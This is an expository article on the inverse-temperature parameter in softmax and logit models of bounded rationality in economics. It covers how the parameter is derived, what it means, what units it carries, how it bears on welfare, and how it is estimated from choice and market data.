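# The inverse-temperature parameter in economic models of bounded rationality: meaning, estimation and calibration to market data

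## The softmax choice rule and what its parameter does

In economic models of choice, the inverse temperature is a parameter that sets how strongly choices respond to differences in payoff. The payoff can be any quantity the chooser is assumed to respond to, such as money, utility, last month's trading profit or the accuracy of a forecast. Economists use the parameter to model people who pick better options more often than worse ones but do not always pick the best. Such models describe commuters choosing between car and bus, players in laboratory games, and traders choosing between ways of forecasting a price.

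The parameter belongs to a formula called the softmax rule, or logit rule. Suppose a person faces a set of options and option a has payoff U(a). Under the rule, the probability of choosing a is

P(a) = exp(βU(a)) / Σ exp(βU(b))

where the sum runs over every option b in the set, a included, and β is the inverse temperature, a number that is zero or positive. The exponential turns each payoff into a positive weight, and the division makes the probabilities add up to one. With two options the formula shrinks to

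P(a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βΔ))

where Δ is the payoff of a minus the payoff of the alternative. Only the difference counts, so payoffs of 3 and 2 lead to the same behaviour as payoffs of 103 and 102.

The table gives the behaviour at five values of β for two options whose payoffs differ by one unit (Δ = 1).

| β | Chance of choosing the better option | Odds in its favour | Worse choices per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
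| 0 | 50% | 1 to 1 | 500 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 1.6 to 1 | 378 |
| 1 | 73% | 2.7 to 1 | 269 |
| 2 | 88% | 7.4 to 1 | 119 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 148 to 1 | 7 |

The odds are the chance of one option divided by the chance of the other. The natural logarithm of each entry in the odds column is the β in the same row, and this holds because Δ is 1. For any two options in a set of any size,

ln [P(a) / P(b)] = β (U(a) − U(b))

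so β times the payoff difference is the log of the odds. This is probably the most useful way to read the parameter. A person with β = 1 who faces a gap of 5 behaves exactly like a person with β = 5 who faces a gap of 1: both choose the better option 99.3% of the time. Choices therefore reveal the product, and "β is 5" has no content until someone adds "per dollar" or "per percentage point". Close to a tie, the formula is nearly a straight line with slope β/4. At β = 1, a payoff advantage of 0.1 lifts the chance of choosing an option from 50% to about 52.5%.

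At β = 0 every weight equals one, so each of n options has probability 1/n, however good or bad it is. As β grows without bound, the probability of choosing the best option approaches one; if several options tie for best, they share that probability equally. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, proves both results and shows that the total probability of the best options always increases with β unless all the payoffs are equal.

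The probability of choosing one of the other options can rise and then fall as β increases. With three options that pay 0, 9 and 10, the probability of choosing the middle one is 33% at β = 0, 41% at β = 0.3 and 27% at β = 1. Helzner shows that, in general, a small rise in β makes an option more likely to be chosen if its payoff is above the average payoff of people's current choices. An increase in the number of people using a second-best fund or forecasting rule is therefore not by itself a sign that people have become less sensitive to payoff.

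### Where the rule came from

The softmax rule grew out of psychology experiments in which subjects compared the strength of two lights or two sounds. Their answers became more random when the two were close in strength, as Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018) recount in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed an axiom to describe such behaviour. His choice axiom treats a choice from a large menu as if it had two stages. The chance of picking an option from the whole menu equals the chance that the pick falls within a smaller group containing that option, times the chance of picking the option when only that group is on offer.

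*Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2020) restates the theorem that Luce derived from his choice axiom. If the axiom holds and each option in every pair has a positive probability of being chosen, then each option a has a number v(a) such that choice probabilities are proportional to exp(v(a)). These numbers are unique up to adding the same constant to all of them. Economists add β to the theorem's formula by assuming that v(a) equals β times some measurable payoff. The axiom does not support this further assumption about people.

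Luce's simplest rule makes the probability of choosing an option equal to its payoff divided by the sum of all payoffs. Goeree and colleagues point out that this ratio breaks down when payoffs can be negative and changes when one adds a constant to every payoff. With payoffs of 2 and 1, the rule gives the better option a probability of 67%. Adding 10 to each payoff lowers this to 52%, although the addition should not affect the choice. Using exponentials of the payoffs solves both problems and allows for a parameter that controls the noise.

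The axiom implies that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is available. This property, called independence of irrelevant alternatives, has bothered economists from early on. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, illustrates the problem with a bicycle and a pony. Suppose people choose each half the time, and a shop then adds a second bicycle that differs only in colour. The softmax rule gives each of the three a third, although one would expect the pony to keep its half and the bicycles to share the rest. Changing β does not fix this, because options with equal payoffs have equal probabilities at every β. Likewise, if a market model lists two nearly identical forecasting rules as separate options, the pair draws more users than a single rule would.

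Daniel McFadden brought the rule into economics in the 1970s as conditional logit, drawing on the psychologists' work, as he later wrote in ACCESS Magazine. The derivation assumes that people maximise their utility exactly, but that the analyst cannot observe part of it. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000) uses σ for the parameter in the exponent, which is inversely proportional to the standard deviation of the unobserved part.

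The name "inverse temperature" comes from physics. The Boltzmann distribution gives the probability that a physical system at temperature T is in a state of a given energy, and lower-energy states are more likely. *Physics and Financial Economics (1776-2014)* (2014) notes that the logit probability has the same form if payoff is treated as negative energy and β as 1/T. Madadi Asl and Sadeghi (2025), in *A theoretical framework to explain non-Nash equilibrium strategic behavior in experimental games*, call players who reliably maximise their payoff "cold" and players who choose nearly at random "hot", and state that the temperature is a metaphor.

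Helzner counts it in the rule's favour that psychology, econometrics and physics arrived at the same formula from different starting points. *Crises and collective socio-economic phenomena* (2012) calls the arguments for the rule "a bit weak" and concludes that the main reason to use it is mathematical convenience, including the ready-made results of statistical physics. The second view seems safer for anyone working with data, because agreement between derivations does not show that people choose this way. The exponential form needs testing along with the value of β.

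Two later uses of the rule matter most for markets. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, applied noisy choice to games, where each player's payoffs depend on the others' equally noisy choices, and fitted the logit version to experimental data. Brock and Hommes (1997), in *A Rational Route to Randomness*, let producers in a goods market choose between forecasting rules based on past performance, and Brock and Hommes (1998), in *Heterogeneous beliefs and routes to chaos in a simple asset pricing model*, applied the idea to asset prices. P(a) is one player's probability of choosing move a in McKelvey and Palfrey's model and the share of people who use rule a in the market models.

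### One parameter under many names

Each of these literatures kept its own notation, and the same letter can mean opposite things.

| Where it appears | Symbol | Usual name | In terms of β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical physics | T | temperature | β = 1/T |
| Conditional logit, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences write it | σ | inverse measure of the spread of hidden utility | β = σ |
| Quantal response games, as in Goeree and colleagues | λ (elsewhere 1/μ) | precision | β = λ |
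| Switching models of markets | β | intensity of choice | β |
| Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues | λ | noise, or unit cost of information | β = 1/λ |
| Helzner | α | sensitivity | β = α |
| Madadi Asl and Sadeghi | β | rationality | β |

The symbol λ is the most likely to cause a mistake, because it multiplies payoff in the literature on games but divides it in the work of Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues. When two options' payoffs differ by 1, λ = 5 means 99.3% correct choices under the first convention and 55% under the second. In Helzner's paper, β stands for the weights that turn an option's features into beliefs and is unrelated to temperature. The quickest way to avoid these mistakes is to check in the source's choice formula whether a larger value makes the higher-payoff option more or less likely to be chosen.

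The parameter's effect also depends on any other terms in the exponent. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues add a constant for each option, which represents prior information and memory. When sensitivity to payoff falls to zero in their version, people choose according to these initial leanings, so the options need not get equal shares.

### Bounded rationality, and the part of it that β describes

Economists often introduce β as a measure of bounded rationality, but Herbert Simon's term has a much wider meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes a perfectly rational agent as one who has complete information about the available options, foresees the consequences of each, and can solve the often very hard problem of finding the best one. In 1955, Simon proposed replacing this ideal with behaviour that fits the information and computing capacity that people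 and other organisms actually have. The term now covers a wide range of theories that depart from perfect rationality.

The softmax rule relaxes the assumptions of perfect rationality much less than Simon did. It keeps the list of options complete, since every option has some chance of selection, and takes the payoffs as given, whether or not the chooser has foreseen the consequences correctly. It relaxes only the last step, from payoffs to choice. Hommes explicitly uses this narrower sense in *Heterogeneous Agent Models* (2005), a review of the market models, where traders are boundedly rational in that most, but not all, use the forecasting rule with the best record.

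An investor can have a high β and still choose badly because of biased beliefs. Suppose an investor thinks fund A will return two percentage points more than fund B, when in truth B will return one point more. If β is 5 per point, the investor picks A more than 99.99% of the time and would earn more on average by choosing at random. If an analyst fits β to the same choices using the true returns as payoffs, the best-fitting non-negative value is zero, because the investor almost always chooses the worse fund. The estimate of β for this investor is therefore 5 or 0, depending on whether U uses the investor's beliefs or the true returns.

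A fund manager who cares about this quarter's ranking rather than the clients' wealth can pursue that ranking with a very high β. Helzner therefore distinguishes what a person believes, what the person wants, and how reliably the person acts on the two together. β measures only the third. In Helzner's simulations, choices under uncertainty were enough to estimate sensitivity fairly precisely but hardly separated beliefs from utilities, so a well-estimated β is no evidence that the analyst has understood what people think or want.

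The softmax rule also cannot reproduce some limits on rationality at any value of β. One example is satisficing, Simon's best-known alternative to maximising, in which a person searches until an option is good enough and then stops. An investor might, for instance, come across funds in random order and accept the first one expected to return at least 5%. Offered funds at 6% and 9%, this investor takes each half the time, which looks like β = 0. Offered funds at 4% and 6%, the same investor always takes the 6% fund, which looks like an infinite β. A softmax model fitted to both choices together would give an intermediate β that describes neither choice.

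Hommes calls the case of infinite β the "neoclassical limit" because everyone then uses the forecasting rule with the highest recent profit. That rule may still be crude, so a higher β does not mean better forecasts. In the goods market that Brock and Hommes studied, a perfect forecast costs money and a naive one is free, so most producers choose the naive one when prices are steady and both forecasts agree. Brock and Hommes found that if such a market is unstable to begin with, a high β leads to chaotic prices.

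These points suggest an order of work for choosing a value of β or judging a published one. The first step is to decide whether β reflects noise in choice, hidden utility or the cost of information, because these can lead to the same formula but call for different payoffs and different uses of the result. The second is to identify the units of payoff, since values of β can't be compared without them. The third is to estimate β by a method that suits the data, whether these are individual choices, play in games, price series or distributions of returns. The last is to check whether the data can distinguish this value from a much larger or smaller one.

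## Deciding what the parameter stands for

Suppose one fund pays one unit more than another, and 73% of investors choose it. The softmax rule fits this with β = 1, but the other 27% may have chosen the lower-paying fund for any of several reasons. They may like something about it that an analyst cannot see, they may be unable to choose without some randomness, or they may have decided that a close comparison was not worth the effort. Economists can derive the softmax rule from each of these explanations, but whether the 27% made a mistake, and what would change their choices, depends on which explanation is correct.

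### Random utility: tastes the analyst cannot see

In McFadden's random utility derivation, a person always picks the option with the highest total utility, so no choice is a mistake. The total utility of option a is U(a) + e(a). The analyst knows only U(a) and treats e(a) as a random draw, independent across options, from a Gumbel distribution. This distribution is bell-shaped with a long right tail, and the chance of a draw below x is exp(−exp(−βx)).

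To get from here to the softmax rule, take any level of utility t and write z for exp(−βt). The chance that option b's total utility is below t is exp(−z exp(βU(b))). Because the draws are independent, the chance that every option is below t is the product of these terms, exp(−zS), where S is the sum of exp(βU(b)) over all options. Option a wins with total utility t if it lands at t and all the others fall below it. Adding up this chance over every possible t means integrating exp(βU(a)) exp(−zS) over z from zero to infinity, which gives

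P(a) = exp(βU(a)) / S

β is then the inverse of the scale of the hidden tastes, whose standard deviation is about 1.28/β. If β is 1 per percentage point of return, that standard deviation is about 1.28 percentage points. An investor who takes the lower-return fund may value its ethical exclusions or may already bank with the provider. A low β means reasons like these matter a lot relative to the measured payoff.

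The weak point of the random-utility interpretation is its assumption that the noise follows a Gumbel distribution. Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, note that random utility produces the softmax rule only with this type of noise, and that nobody has given a clear economic or psychological reason for assuming it. Wolpert, Harré and colleagues (2012), in *Hysteresis effects of changing the parameters of noncooperative games*, say that economists adopted the Gumbel distribution because it makes the calculation easy.

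### A minimum amount of randomness

Foley (2020), in *Information theory and behavior*, starts from people who want the highest payoff but cannot make their behaviour fully predictable. The measure of unpredictability is entropy, H = −Σ P(a) ln P(a). It is zero when one option is certain and reaches its maximum, ln n, when all n options are equally likely. The person maximises the average payoff Σ P(a)U(a) subject to H being at least some minimum. With a multiplier T on the entropy constraint and κ on the requirement that probabilities add up to one, the condition for a maximum is

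U(a) − T [ln P(a) + 1] − κ = 0

This makes ln P(a) equal to U(a)/T plus a constant, which is the softmax rule with β = 1/T. The multiplier T is the average payoff the person would gain per unit of entropy if the minimum were slightly lower. The person would take the better fund every time if they could, so a low β is a sign of error and the 27% are slips.

Wolpert and colleagues derive the same formula from the viewpoint of an outside observer who knows only a player's average payoff and wants to predict the player's choices without assuming anything more. The most cautious prediction is the highest-entropy distribution that gives the right average, which is softmax. They stress that the result describes how the observer should predict and is not a model of how people choose. This justification gives no grounds for calling the 27% mistaken, because β only summarises what the observer knows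 about the average payoff.

### A cost of departing from a default

People often arrive at a choice with a habit or a prior leaning. Let p(a) be the default, the probability of choosing a before the person has looked at the current payoffs. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σ P(a) ln[P(a)/p(a)], measures how far the final choice probabilities move from the default and is zero if they do not move. If each unit of divergence costs T, the person maximises

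Σ P(a)U(a) − T Σ P(a) ln[P(a)/p(a)]

The condition for a maximum is the same as before except that ln P(a) − ln p(a) replaces ln P(a), and it gives

P(a) = p(a) exp(U(a)/T) / Σ p(b) exp(U(b)/T)

*A maximum entropy model of bounded rational decision-making with prior beliefs* (Evans and Prokopenko, 2021) takes this version from Ortega and Braun's 2013 work on the thermodynamics of decisions and applies it to the Sydney housing market. When T is very large, people choose according to the default probabilities. If the default gives every option the same probability, the divergence equals ln n − H, so the model reduces to the ordinary softmax rule.

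Evans and Prokopenko also show that a default probability p(a) has the same effect as adding T ln p(a) to the payoff of action a. An investor whose default is to keep the current fund with probability 90% will switch half the time only if the new fund pays 2.2T more. If it pays 1 more and T is 1, the investor switches 23% of the time. Because most investors in this example choose the worse fund, an analyst who left out the default would estimate β at about −1.2, or at zero if the method rules out negative values, when the correct value is 1.

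Here a low β is sensible, because finding a better choice would have cost the investor more than the extra payoff.

### Rational inattention: choosing the default

An analyst who can pick any default can fit almost anything. Matějka and McKay remove this freedom by using rational inattention, a theory that Christopher Sims developed in macroeconomics. A person starts with beliefs about what each option might pay, decides what to investigate and how thoroughly, and then takes the option that looks best. The cost of information is T times the average divergence between the person's choice probabilities once payoffs are given and the person's overall choice probabilities. If v(a) is the actual payoff of option a, the best strategy gives

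P(a, given v) = P⁰(a) exp(v(a)/T) / Σ P⁰(b) exp(v(b)/T)

where P⁰(a) is the average of P(a, given v) over all the payoffs the person thinks possible. The default is now part of the solution. Kristensen and Zhu (2026), in *Identification of Rational Inattention—Additive Random Utility Models*, restate the result that the best default maximises the average of T ln Σ P⁰(a) exp(v(a)/T). If the options look alike beforehand, P⁰ is equal for all of them and the formula is ordinary softmax.

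When the options look different, the result can be far from softmax. Suppose an investor considers leaving a fund for a new one that will earn either 0.5 more or 1.5 less, with equal probability. At T = 1, the best default probability of choosing the new fund is zero, so the investor never looks into it and never switches, even when the new fund is better. At T = 0.5, the best default probability is 24%, and the investor switches 46% of the time if the new fund is better and 1.5% of the time if it is worse. Ordinary softmax with β = 2 would give switching rates of 73% and 5%.

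### Larger stakes and better information

These interpretations lead to different predictions when the choice problem changes. Suppose all payoffs double in the 73% case. Under random utility, the hidden tastes stay the same, so the share choosing the better fund rises to 88%. The same happens if information has a fixed price T and the default gives both funds equal probability. But if people face a fixed minimum of entropy, the share stays at 73%, because the same probabilities still give the highest average payoff, and T doubles while β halves.

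Anyone who estimates β in a small-stakes experiment and applies it to large investments assumes that T is a fixed price or a fixed spread of tastes. Evans and Prokopenko make this choice openly, treating T as the parameter to fit because they have no data from which to set the limit.

A fixed minimum of entropy also implies that adding a third fund, as poor as the worse of the two, raises the chance of choosing the best fund from 73% to 83%. This happens because people can reach the required entropy with fewer errors when those errors are spread over two poor funds. This seems hard to defend as a description of investors, which is a reason to prefer a fixed T.

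Under rational inattention, higher stakes also change what people choose to examine. Doubling the payoffs of the new fund at T = 1 has the same effect as halving T. The investor, who never switched before, now switches 46% of the time when the new fund is better.

Clearer information should make no difference under random utility, where people already know their own payoffs. Under the other cost-based interpretations it lowers T, but this does not make people more sensitive to every part of the payoff. *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (Wang, 2026) studies workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for short paid tasks, who see the pay but must work out how hard a task will be for them. At the estimated information costs, the model predicts that workers take a task 2.62% of the time, with a wage elasticity of 0.287 (the percentage rise in task-taking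 for each 1% rise in pay). If information were free, it predicts that they would take a task 12.87% of the time, with an elasticity of only 0.037.

This is because workers who cannot easily find out how hard a task is have to judge it mainly by the pay. The same happens in the fund example. Suppose the new fund's fee is visible and the rest of its relative payoff is either +1 or −1. At T = 1, the investor goes from never switching to always switching as the visible part rises from −0.43 to +0.43. At T = 0.5, the visible part has to rise from −0.66 to +0.66 to produce the same change. When information is more costly, people respond more sharply to what they can see and less to what they would have to investigate. An analyst who fits a simple softmax rule to fees or wages could therefore get a *higher* β where information is more costly.

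### The red bus and the blue bus

The bicycle-and-pony problem from the previous section is better known in a transport version, which Evans and Prokopenko trace to Debreu and McFadden. A commuter takes a car half the time and a blue bus half the time, and the bus company then adds a red bus that differs only in colour. The softmax rule again gives each option a third, although the commuter should still take the car half the time. Evans and Prokopenko mention that the same problem could arise when an investor adds a stock similar to one already in the portfolio.

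They say that a default p(a) avoids the problem. But dividing the formula for the car by the formula for the blue bus gives

P(car) / P(blue) = [p(car) / p(blue)] × exp[(U(car) − U(blue)) / T]

and the red bus appears nowhere on the right-hand side. If the default treats the car and the blue bus equally and this does not change, the two stay equally likely, whatever weight the red bus gets. The car can then keep its half only if nobody ever takes the red bus. To get the expected shares, the analyst has to change the default ratio of car to blue bus from 1:1 to 2:1 when the red bus arrives. Starting with 2:1 does not help, because the car would then have had two thirds of the trips before there was a red bus.

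A default can reproduce any choice shares in a single menu, but if the default is fixed, choices still satisfy the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Evans and Prokopenko's claim is correct only if the default changes with the menu, and their formula includes no rule for how it should change.

Rational inattention does say how. The two buses have the same payoff in every situation, so the sum that determines the best default contains only their combined weight:

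P⁰(car) exp(v(car)/T) + [P⁰(blue) + P⁰(red)] exp(v(bus)/T)

With two identical buses, the problem is the same as with one. The probability of choosing the car is still one half, and the probabilities for the two buses add up to the other half. Matějka and McKay prove in general that adding a duplicate doesn't change the probabilities of choosing the other options. The theory does not determine how the buses' half is divided between them, because Kristensen and Zhu's condition for a unique default fails when two options are identical.

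The result also requires people to know beforehand that the two buses are equivalent. In *Rational Inattention to States and Choice Characteristics*, Engh (2025) studies people for whom telling options apart takes effort. Their choices are biased towards the most common characteristics, so adding buses could again draw commuters away from their cars.

When the default depends on the menu, adding an option can make an existing one more popular. Matějka and McKay point out that this is impossible under random utility. For example, the investor who never switches at T = 1 could be offered a third fund that earns 2 more than the current one when the new fund does badly, and 2 less when the new fund does well. It is then worth finding out how the new fund will do, and that fund's share rises from zero to 47%.

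Random utility models can handle the bus problem by letting the hidden tastes for similar options be correlated. The usual version is nested logit, which puts both buses in one group and measures how distinct they are with a number ζ between 0 and 1. With equal payoffs, the car's share is 1/(1 + 2^ζ), which is 33% at ζ = 1, 41% at ζ = 0.5 and close to 50% as ζ approaches zero. However, the model no longer has a single sensitivity. The log of the odds between the two buses is their payoff difference times β/ζ, so with β = 1 and ζ = 0.5, people respond to a difference between buses with a sensitivity of 2, twice β.

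Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues (2017), in *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention*, show that nested logit can also be interpreted as a model of attention, in which learning about one bus tells people something about the other. In their five-option example, people found the best option over 35% of the time with this shared information and 28% of the time without it.

### Welfare

The meaning of β matters most for judging whether people are well off and whether to intervene. Under random utility, welfare is the average utility of the option each person picks, including their hidden tastes. If those tastes average zero, welfare equals T ln Σ exp(U(a)/T), often called the log-sum. If choices must have a minimum entropy, welfare is the average payoff. If people incur a penalty for leaving a default p, welfare is the average payoff minus the penalty, which equals T ln Σ p(a) exp(U(a)/T).

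The table applies these formulas to two funds that pay 1 and 0. The last column shows the effect of putting everyone into the better-paying fund, assuming that whoever does this can identify it for free.

| Meaning of β | Welfare at β = 1 | Welfare at β = 0.5 | Effect of assigning the better-paying fund at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden tastes | 1.31 | 1.95 | −0.31 |
| Minimum entropy | 0.73 | 0.62 | +0.27 |
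| Information cost, equal default | 0.62 | 0.56 | +0.38 |

So the same choices can support opposite policies. Assigning the 27% the other fund harms them if they have tastes that the analyst cannot see, but helps them if they made a mistake or saved effort. A lower β also means lower welfare in the last two rows but higher welfare in the first, because having a choice is more valuable when tastes vary more.

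If T, the menu and the default stay the same, a small rise in the payoff of option a increases welfare by P(a) per unit, whether T reflects hidden tastes or information costs. An analyst who only wants to value a small fee cut may therefore not need to decide between the two interpretations. However, they can value a new option differently. Suppose commuters can take a car or a blue bus, and a red bus is added that differs from the blue one only in colour. If all payoffs are equal, the log-sum, which measures welfare under hidden tastes, rises by about 0.41T, whereas under rational inattention the duplicate bus adds no welfare.

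Foley finds that when two people who value a good equally trade, the one with the lower temperature T systematically takes surplus from the other. This is a loss for the high-temperature trader if T reflects a limit on behaviour, but if T reflects hidden tastes, the trader may have wanted part of what looks like a loss.

Costly attention does not by itself justify intervention either. Wang cites a 2025 result by Angeletos and Sastry that competitive markets are efficient when people can insure against every risk and information costs take the form used in rational inattention. With some other forms of information cost, simpler prices or markets would make people better off.

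### Separating attention costs from tastes

Choice probabilities alone cannot show whether β measures attention or taste. Fosgerau and colleagues prove that every random utility model with additive tastes has an information-cost model with exactly the same choice probabilities, and the reverse holds for a broad class of information costs. A good fit of the softmax rule is therefore not evidence for one interpretation over the other. Two papers from November 2026 show what further data would distinguish them.

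Wang uses the fact that costly information makes people respond more sharply to what they can see. For each type of job posting, the share of workers who accept at each wage gives the distribution of reservation wages, the lowest wages at which workers would take the task. The spread of this distribution reflects only tastes when information is free and is narrower when information is costly, so Wang infers the cost from the amount of narrowing. In the Mechanical Turk data collected by Dube and colleagues, estimated costs were close to zero when a posting specified both the task and the amount of work.

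Kristensen and Zhu use variation in the part of the payoff that people have to investigate. With everything else fixed, T equals the change in that part divided by the change in the log odds. In the earlier fund example, the investor switched 46% of the time in the good case and 1.5% in the bad one. The log odds are −0.18 and −4.18, a difference of 4, and the payoffs differ by 2, so T is 0.5. The default cancels out, so the analyst does not need to know it.

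| Data or assumption | Wang | Kristensen and Zhu |
|---|---|---|
| Choices | Shares choosing each option in many markets | Individual choices |
| Visible payoff | A continuously varying measure, such as a wage | Variables that people know before they choose |
| Payoff people must investigate | Unobserved, and independent of the wage and the information cost | Depends at least partly on variables the analyst observes |
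| Information cost | A variable that changes the cost but not the visible payoff, with costs at or near zero somewhere | Variables that change only the cost, which can stay above zero |
| People's beliefs | Match the true distribution of payoffs | May be wrong |

Kristensen and Zhu's method also requires the analyst to know in advance which variables belong in which row. A fund's star rating, for example, could be part of the visible payoff or a way of making information easier to obtain, and the data do not show which. If people also differ in ways the analyst cannot observe, the analyst must know part of the information-cost function beforehand, and Kristensen and Zhu see little hope of recovering people's beliefs without very strong assumptions.

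Both papers assume the information cost that Matějka and McKay use. Wang describes laboratory experiments by Dean and Neligh in which people's choices were broadly consistent with weighing the benefits of information against some cost, but these results don't establish this particular formula for it.

The cleanest source of such data on fund choice would probably be an experiment that varies fees and the clarity of fund documents separately. A price series contains neither individual choices nor a measure of information cost, so an analyst who estimates β from prices has to justify their interpretation of it on other grounds.

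## Fixing payoff units so that a value can be read

Whatever β stands for, an analyst can infer only the product of β and payoff from choices, so doubling every payoff and halving β changes nothing the analyst can observe. β therefore has the inverse of the payoff's units. A β of 2 per euro equals 0.02 per euro cent, because a payoff gap of one euro is 100 cents and the product is 2 either way.

The same arithmetic applies to less obvious changes of unit. A β of 2 per percentage point of return becomes 200 if returns are recorded as fractions, with one point as 0.01. Counting steady profits per year instead of per month makes them 12 times as large and divides β by 12. Many market models use squared forecast errors as the payoff, so β is per squared euro when prices are in euros, and switching to cents divides it by 10,000.

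Expressing the same payoffs in cents instead of euros cannot change what people do, but paying them a hundred times as much might. Experiments that multiply the stakes of a game test whether β per euro stays the same.

### Reading β as a payoff gap

A value of β is easier to judge when converted to an amount of money. People choose the better of two options 90% of the time, or at odds of 9 to 1, when the payoff gap is ln(9)/β. If β is 2 per euro, that gap is 1.10 euros. The gap is 0.55 euros for 75% and 2.30 euros for 99%.

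The next step is to compare this gap with the gaps people face. If two forecasting rules usually differ by 0.10 euros of profit, a β of 2 per euro means that 55% of traders use the better one, which is close to chance. If the rules usually differ by 5 euros, practically everyone uses the better one at the same β.

The conversion applies to a choice between two options. If one fund competes with nine others that are all worse by the same amount, that gap must be ln(81)/β for 90% of people to choose the better fund, or 2.20 euros at β = 2. The conversion also changes when the payoff is the logarithm of an amount of money. β then has no money units, and 90% of people choose the larger of two amounts when it is 9^(1/β) times the smaller, or three times at β = 2.

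### Relative performance as a common scale

Estimates from different markets are hard to compare even in the same currency, because an error of one euro is large for some assets and trivial for others. One solution comes from a model estimated by ter Ellen, Hommes and Zwinkels (2017), in *Comparing Behavioural Heterogeneity Across Asset Classes*, for shares, currencies, commodities, house prices and consumer prices. Its traders are either fundamentalists, who expect the price to return to its fundamental value, or chartists, who expect it to move further away. If E(F) and E(C) are the two groups' latest absolute forecast errors, the share of fundamentalists is

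n(F) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β [E(C) − E(F)] / [E(C) + E(F)]))

The exponent in the ordinary switching model contains only the difference between the two errors. Dividing this difference by their sum, as ter Ellen and Zwinkels first did in 2010, gives a number between −1 and 1 whatever the currency or the size of the errors. Ter Ellen and colleagues note that it also makes a few episodes with extreme errors less likely to drive the estimate.

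With this formula, β limits how far the shares can move. At β = 1, the share of fundamentalists always lies between 27% and 73%, even if one group forecasts perfectly. A group can attract 90% of traders only if β is above 2.2. At β = 5, a group reaches 90% when the other group's error is 2.6 times its own, and at β = 10, 1.6 times is enough.

Dividing by the total error also changes the assumption about behaviour, because only relative performance then matters. If two rules have errors of 1 and 3 euros, 88% of traders use the better one with β = 1 per euro in the ordinary model or β = 4 in the relative model. If the errors shrink to 1 and 3 cents, the share stays at 88% in the relative model but falls to 50.5% in the ordinary one. Sensitivity per euro in the relative model is β divided by the total error, so traders become a hundred times as sensitive to a euro when errors are a hundred times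 smaller. For a price of information to produce this, it would have to fall in proportion to the errors, and I see no obvious reason why it should.

Relative performance also requires a performance measure that is always positive. Forecast errors meet this condition, but profits can be negative. If one rule loses 1 euro and the other loses 3, the difference is 2 and the sum is −4, so the formula gives the larger share of traders to the rule with the larger loss. If one rule gains exactly what the other loses, the sum is zero and the formula is undefined.

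No single constant converts a β from the ordinary model to the relative one, and the same β can imply different price behaviour in each. In simulations by ter Ellen and colleagues, fundamentalists expected the gap between price and fundamental value to shrink to 80% of its size, and chartists expected it to grow to 110%. The price stopped settling at its fundamental value once β passed 6.95 in the ordinary model and 2.05 in the relative one. β values from two relative models may not be comparable either, if only one model squares the errors. When two errors are close, squaring them roughly doubles their relative difference, so β is about half as large for the same behaviour.

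### When the payoffs have to be estimated too

So far the payoffs have been known, but often the analyst sees only the features of each option and has to estimate how much people care about them. Suppose investors choose between funds by return and by an ethical rating in stars, and the log odds of choosing one fund over another rise by 2 for each extra percentage point of return and by 1 for each extra star. Every row of this table describes these investors equally well.

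| What the analyst fixes | β | Weight on a point of return | Weight on a star |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff is in points of return | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| β is 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Weights add up to 1 | 3 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Squared weights add up to 1 | 2.24 | 0.89 | 0.45 |

The data determine that a star is worth half a point of return, but β can take any value until the analyst fixes a scale. The first row is the best choice when one of the features is money or a return, because β then has units that a reader can check. The second is common when no such feature exists. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025), which infers what people value from their sequences of actions, sets the temperature to 1 and measures all rewards in the resulting units. This does not harm predictions of choices, but β equals 1 here by assumption, so it does not measure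 anyone's rationality.

*The Missing Coefficients* (2026) uses the third row. Its weights are non-negative and add up to one, so β is the sum of the fitted coefficients. The options must also differ in enough ways to separate the weights. If funds with higher returns always had proportionally more stars, for instance, the analyst could not tell how much each feature matters on any scale. Another weakness is that the sum depends on the units of every feature. If the analyst records returns in hundredths of a point, the coefficients become 0.02 and 1, and β drops from 3 to 1.02 even though the investors have not changed.

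*Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) uses the assumption in the fourth row to infer both payoffs and the temperature T from play in two-player games where one player's gain is the other's loss. The paper regresses the log odds between moves on the moves' features, which gives the payoff weights divided by T. It then assumes that the length of the weight vector (the square root of the sum of squared weights) is known, which determines T. The method needs features that vary enough and players who do not choose all their moves equally often.

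In simulated games with a true T of 2, the method's average error in the weights was 0.12. An existing method that takes T as given had an error of 0.50 with T set to 1, and 1.04 with T set to 4. This comparison mainly shows that a correct assumption about scale gives smaller errors than a wrong one, because the new method was given the true length of the weight vector, which was 1. Setting T to half its true value halves every estimated weight, which by itself produces an error of 0.5. Virk and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong length rescales T in proportion, while the relative weights remain accurate.

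With lotteries, analysts can fix the range of utility instead, giving the worst outcome a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1. Chen and Liu (2026) do this in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* to estimate a whole utility curve together with β. For example, a person might choose between 50 euros for sure and a lottery that pays 100 euros with probability p and nothing otherwise. The log odds of taking the sure sum are β[u(50) − p]. If the person takes it 88% of the time when p is 0.5 and 27% of the time when p is 0.8, the log odds fall from 2 to −1. A rise of 0.3 in p has lowered them by 3, so β is 10 and u(50) is 0.7.

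If the analyst had let utility run from 0 to 100, the same choices would have given a β of 0.1 and a u(50) of 70. Chen and Liu say in a footnote that choices cannot separate the utility curve from the noise, so only the fixed range separates them. Their method has a unique solution if the lotteries vary enough to determine utility at every prize and the estimated β is above zero. If a single curve of the permitted shape explains every choice, the estimate of β rises to the upper limit the analyst has set.

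A β estimated this way is measured per full range of outcomes, so it depends on the size of that range. If a second experiment doubles the range by offering prizes of up to 200 euros, and a person with linear utility responds to each euro as before, β doubles. Helzner fixes utility in the same way and therefore compares values only within one experimental design.

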